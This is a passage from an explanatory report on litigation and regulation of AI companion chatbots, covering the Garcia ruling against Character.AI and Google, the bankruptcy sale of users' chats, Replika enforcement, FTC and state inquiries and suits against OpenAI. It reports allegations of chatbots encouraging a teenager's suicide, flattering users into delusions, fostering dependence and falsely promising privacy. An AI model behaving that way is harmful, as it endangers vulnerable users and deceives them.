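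| Unjust enrichment | The company profited from her son's fees and data | May continue |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The companies' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

The companies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights, according to a news report carried by Middle Tennessee State University. But she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", and she could have changed her mind after seeing more evidence.

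Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech, and that the harder question is who is speaking. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. Goldman also points to an Illinois court that had rejected addiction claims over the game Roblox on free-speech grounds.

### Design, warnings and testing

Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, so Judge Conway separated the app from what its characters say. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". A product liability claim can therefore rest on a missing age check, but not on a character's opinion about death.

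Goldman argues that the line between design and speech isn't real, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what its characters say. He is right about some features. A system prompt that makes a character jealous is a design decision, but it affects only the character's words. But a court can judge an age check or a report button without reading any messages, so the distinction works for at least some safeguards.

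He also argued that a missing age check could never be a defect because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which weakens his argument, at least for sexual material.

The part of the ruling most relevant to pre-release evaluation concerns Google. Garcia alleged that Google decided in 2021 not to launch the chatbot model after employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman objects that Google or Character.AI may have fixed the problem before the later product came out, a possibility the judge could not consider at that stage.

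A company that has records of a warning, the change it made in response and a test of that change would be in a much better position than one with no records, although a cautious lawyer might conclude that employees should put fewer concerns in writing.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. If courts adopted that theory widely, a developer that supplies its model to a companion app could share responsibility for a harm it never tested for. Goldman fears that developers would respond by using their models only in their own products. Developers could also require their customers to test the finished app.

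Conway discussed the claim about warnings only briefly, relying on Garcia's statement that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. Conway didn't decide what a warning should say or whether it should go to the parent or the child. Courts might disagree about whether a line at the bottom of the screen stating that the character isn't real is an adequate warning or a useless one.

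### What the settlements left undecided

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several other families' suits. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled for an undisclosed amount. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. The companies had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE explains, and the settlement removed the need for one. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

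The public also lost the chance of a trial where Character.AI's staff would have had to explain under oath how they tested the app for teenagers. Their testimony would have been valuable because the company has published little about its tests.

The families still had good reasons to settle. A trial would have exposed their children's most private messages, and the families might have lost. They might also have won only after Character.AI went bankrupt, which it did nine months after the settlement.

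### Why it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death

A plaintiff generally has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. The facts Garcia alleged, as summarised by the legal-education company Quimbee, include strong evidence of a connection. Five days after his parents took away his phone, Setzer found it and asked the Daenerys character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The character said yes, and he died moments later.

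The defence could still have offered other explanations. Setzer's therapist blamed social media without knowing about Character.AI. And "come home" is an invitation to die only to someone who knows what Setzer and the chatbot had been discussing, so a jury would have had to read much of the earlier conversation and decide how a 14-year-old understood it.

Timing alone proves little, because some users of any popular app will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 in 100,000 teenagers die this way each year. Character.AI has about 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. If each belonged to a different teenager, the expected number of deaths among them would be

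2,100,000 × 5 / 100,000 = 105 a year

even if the app had no effect at all.

A researcher could compare users with similar teenagers who don't use companions. If using one multiplies the risk of suicide by R, the share of users' deaths that the app accounts for is

(R − 1) / R

This passes 50%, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, only when R is above 2. At an R of 1.5, the app would account for a third of its users' deaths, but no single family could win on that statistic alone. No known study has measured R for companion personas. Measuring it well would be difficult because people who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to seek out a companion.

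Chat records can give families evidence about one person, which most statistics can't, but they can also help the defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, which could be true even if the parents' allegation is also true.

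### The states and Character.AI

Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they "identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations", though no court had confirmed any. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Kentucky has also filed a complaint, which the states cite in the bankruptcy case.

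Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. They pointed out that the company had restricted minors' chats voluntarily, so a new owner could lift the restrictions. State companion chatbot laws would still apply, but they don't ban open-ended chat for all teenagers.

### The sale of users' conversations

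The main dispute in the bankruptcy is over the chat histories. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company offered its platform for sale with the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts. The data also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.

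Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids selling personal data needs special permission to sell it, and the court must first hear from an independent privacy expert called a consumer privacy ombudsman. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 30 October the judge only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. He later ordered that one be appointed, and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, chose the data-privacy expert Lucy Thompson, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

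On 14 November, Character.AI picked an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

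The signed contract protected the buyer much better than the users. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, it required a court order that moved the chats "without requiring any further consent" and cleared the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent, age checks and minors expire when the sale closes. A parent who discovers a harmful old conversation next year might therefore be unable to hold the new owner liable, and the old owner could be insolvent.

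Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character AI users' private chats. They argued that state law forbids the sale of chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors. A buyer would also have no obligation to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. Some users may not have expected a sale, because a therapist character had told testers that anything they shared would stay private.

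Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, almost two and a half times the opening bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chats, and that no under-18 users' accounts or data would transfer.

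Keeping the chats available benefits some adults, who would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years. Excluding minors' accounts meets much of the states' objection, but it may not cover everything that children wrote. Someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 is an adult now, so that account could transfer with the old messages in it. The account of a 13-year-old who gave a false birth date could also transfer.

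The sale also includes the company's AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that these may derive from data the company had no right to collect, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built them. In 2022, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, required the diet company WW to destroy algorithms it had built with data illegally collected from children. Whether anything similar applies to Character.AI depends on facts that nobody has established in court.

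The judge still has to approve the sale, and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Under the contract, the order can't impose duties that the buyer hasn't accepted, so strict privacy terms could cause Smirks and Pangs to withdraw. The company has a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, which should reduce that threat. A sensible order would at least let users delete their data before and after the sale, and would decide which messages to exclude based on the user's age when they wrote them rather than their age today.

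### Replika in Italy and the United States

In February 2023, long before the first American legal settlement over a companion chatbot, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It said Replika gave children replies unsuitable for their age. It also found that the app didn't check ages and had no way to block users who said they were minors.

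In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing people's data and had not explained the processing properly. Luka had introduced age checks by then, but the authority still considered them inadequate. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

Unlike the American settlements, this decision contains official findings about a companion product. The findings concern data and age checks and do not establish that Replika made anyone dependent or ill. An advantage of privacy law for this kind of product is that a data-protection authority could require Luka to identify children without first proving that a conversation had harmed a child.

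Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025. They alleged that Luka, the company that makes Replika, used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and designed the app to encourage emotional dependence. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to bring a case in response. It is not known to have taken public action against Luka since.

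### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Luka did not receive an order. The orders were part of a study, so the FTC could issue them without suspecting any of the companies of breaking the law.

It asked how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment". It also asked how they approve characters, make money from engagement, enforce age limits, inform users and parents about risks, and use what people tell the chatbot. Those questions cover most of what is missing from the public record. A full answer from xAI, for example, should reveal whether anyone tested Ani for emotional dependence in users before release.

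The FTC is not known to have published any findings from the study by early December 2026. A similar study of social media and video companies took 45 months, from the agency's orders in December 2020 to its report in September 2024. At that pace the companion report would appear in June 2029, when most of the products it describes will probably have changed greatly. A short interim report on which companies test for dependence, and when, would be more useful than a thorough one published several model generations later.

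In October 2025, Australia's eSafety regulator used a similar power to send legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protect children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of suicide and self-harm. The list includes smaller companion apps that the American inquiry left out. A company that fails to answer a notice risks a fine of up to A$825,000 a day.

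### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report. Private plaintiffs had also filed dozens of suits by then.

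The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "fake friend" and coached people to die by suicide. The suits go well beyond companionship, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also concern hacking. No court is known to have ruled on any of these allegations.

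OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep improving them. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The Singaporean test MIRROR-Eval supports OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry, since ChatGPT's model handled suicidal crises far better than Grok or the companion apps did. But a central question in a consumer-protection case is whether OpenAI's own statements about safety are accurate, and being safer than its competitors doesn't show that they are.

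The states sued under a law that generally requires them to prove that OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This approach has a good record against technology companies. It yielded $942 million from Meta, according to the Platformer report. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits against OpenAI came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

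In these cases, the states would have strong evidence of deception if OpenAI's staff measured a serious failure in testing while the company advertised the product as safe, but test results that supported the advertising would help OpenAI. The states can also point out that OpenAI itself linked the flattery of the updated GPT-4o to mental health risks. OpenAI can answer that it withdrew the update within days, which is some evidence against a deliberate plan to exploit people's trust.

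### Ofcom and the companions outside British law

Ofcom has so far addressed AI companions partly through research. On 24 November 2026 it published *Artificial Intimacy*, which combines a discussion paper with supporting evidence on how people in Britain use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. The discussion paper creates no duties for companies. The same day, Ofcom reported that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. Those figures include homework helpers, so the share of children who use a companion persona must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

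The Online Safety Act mostly does not cover apps in which each person talks only to a private character, which is close to how Replika's basic product works. A company whose users share characters, as Character.AI's do, could therefore avoid the Act's duties by removing that feature, even if its conversations became no safer.

The government's plan to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots would close part of this gap. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so a companion that did it would be an obvious target for the new duties. But acting jealous or telling a lonely person to stop seeing their friends is legal, so a companion that did either could still fall outside the duties.
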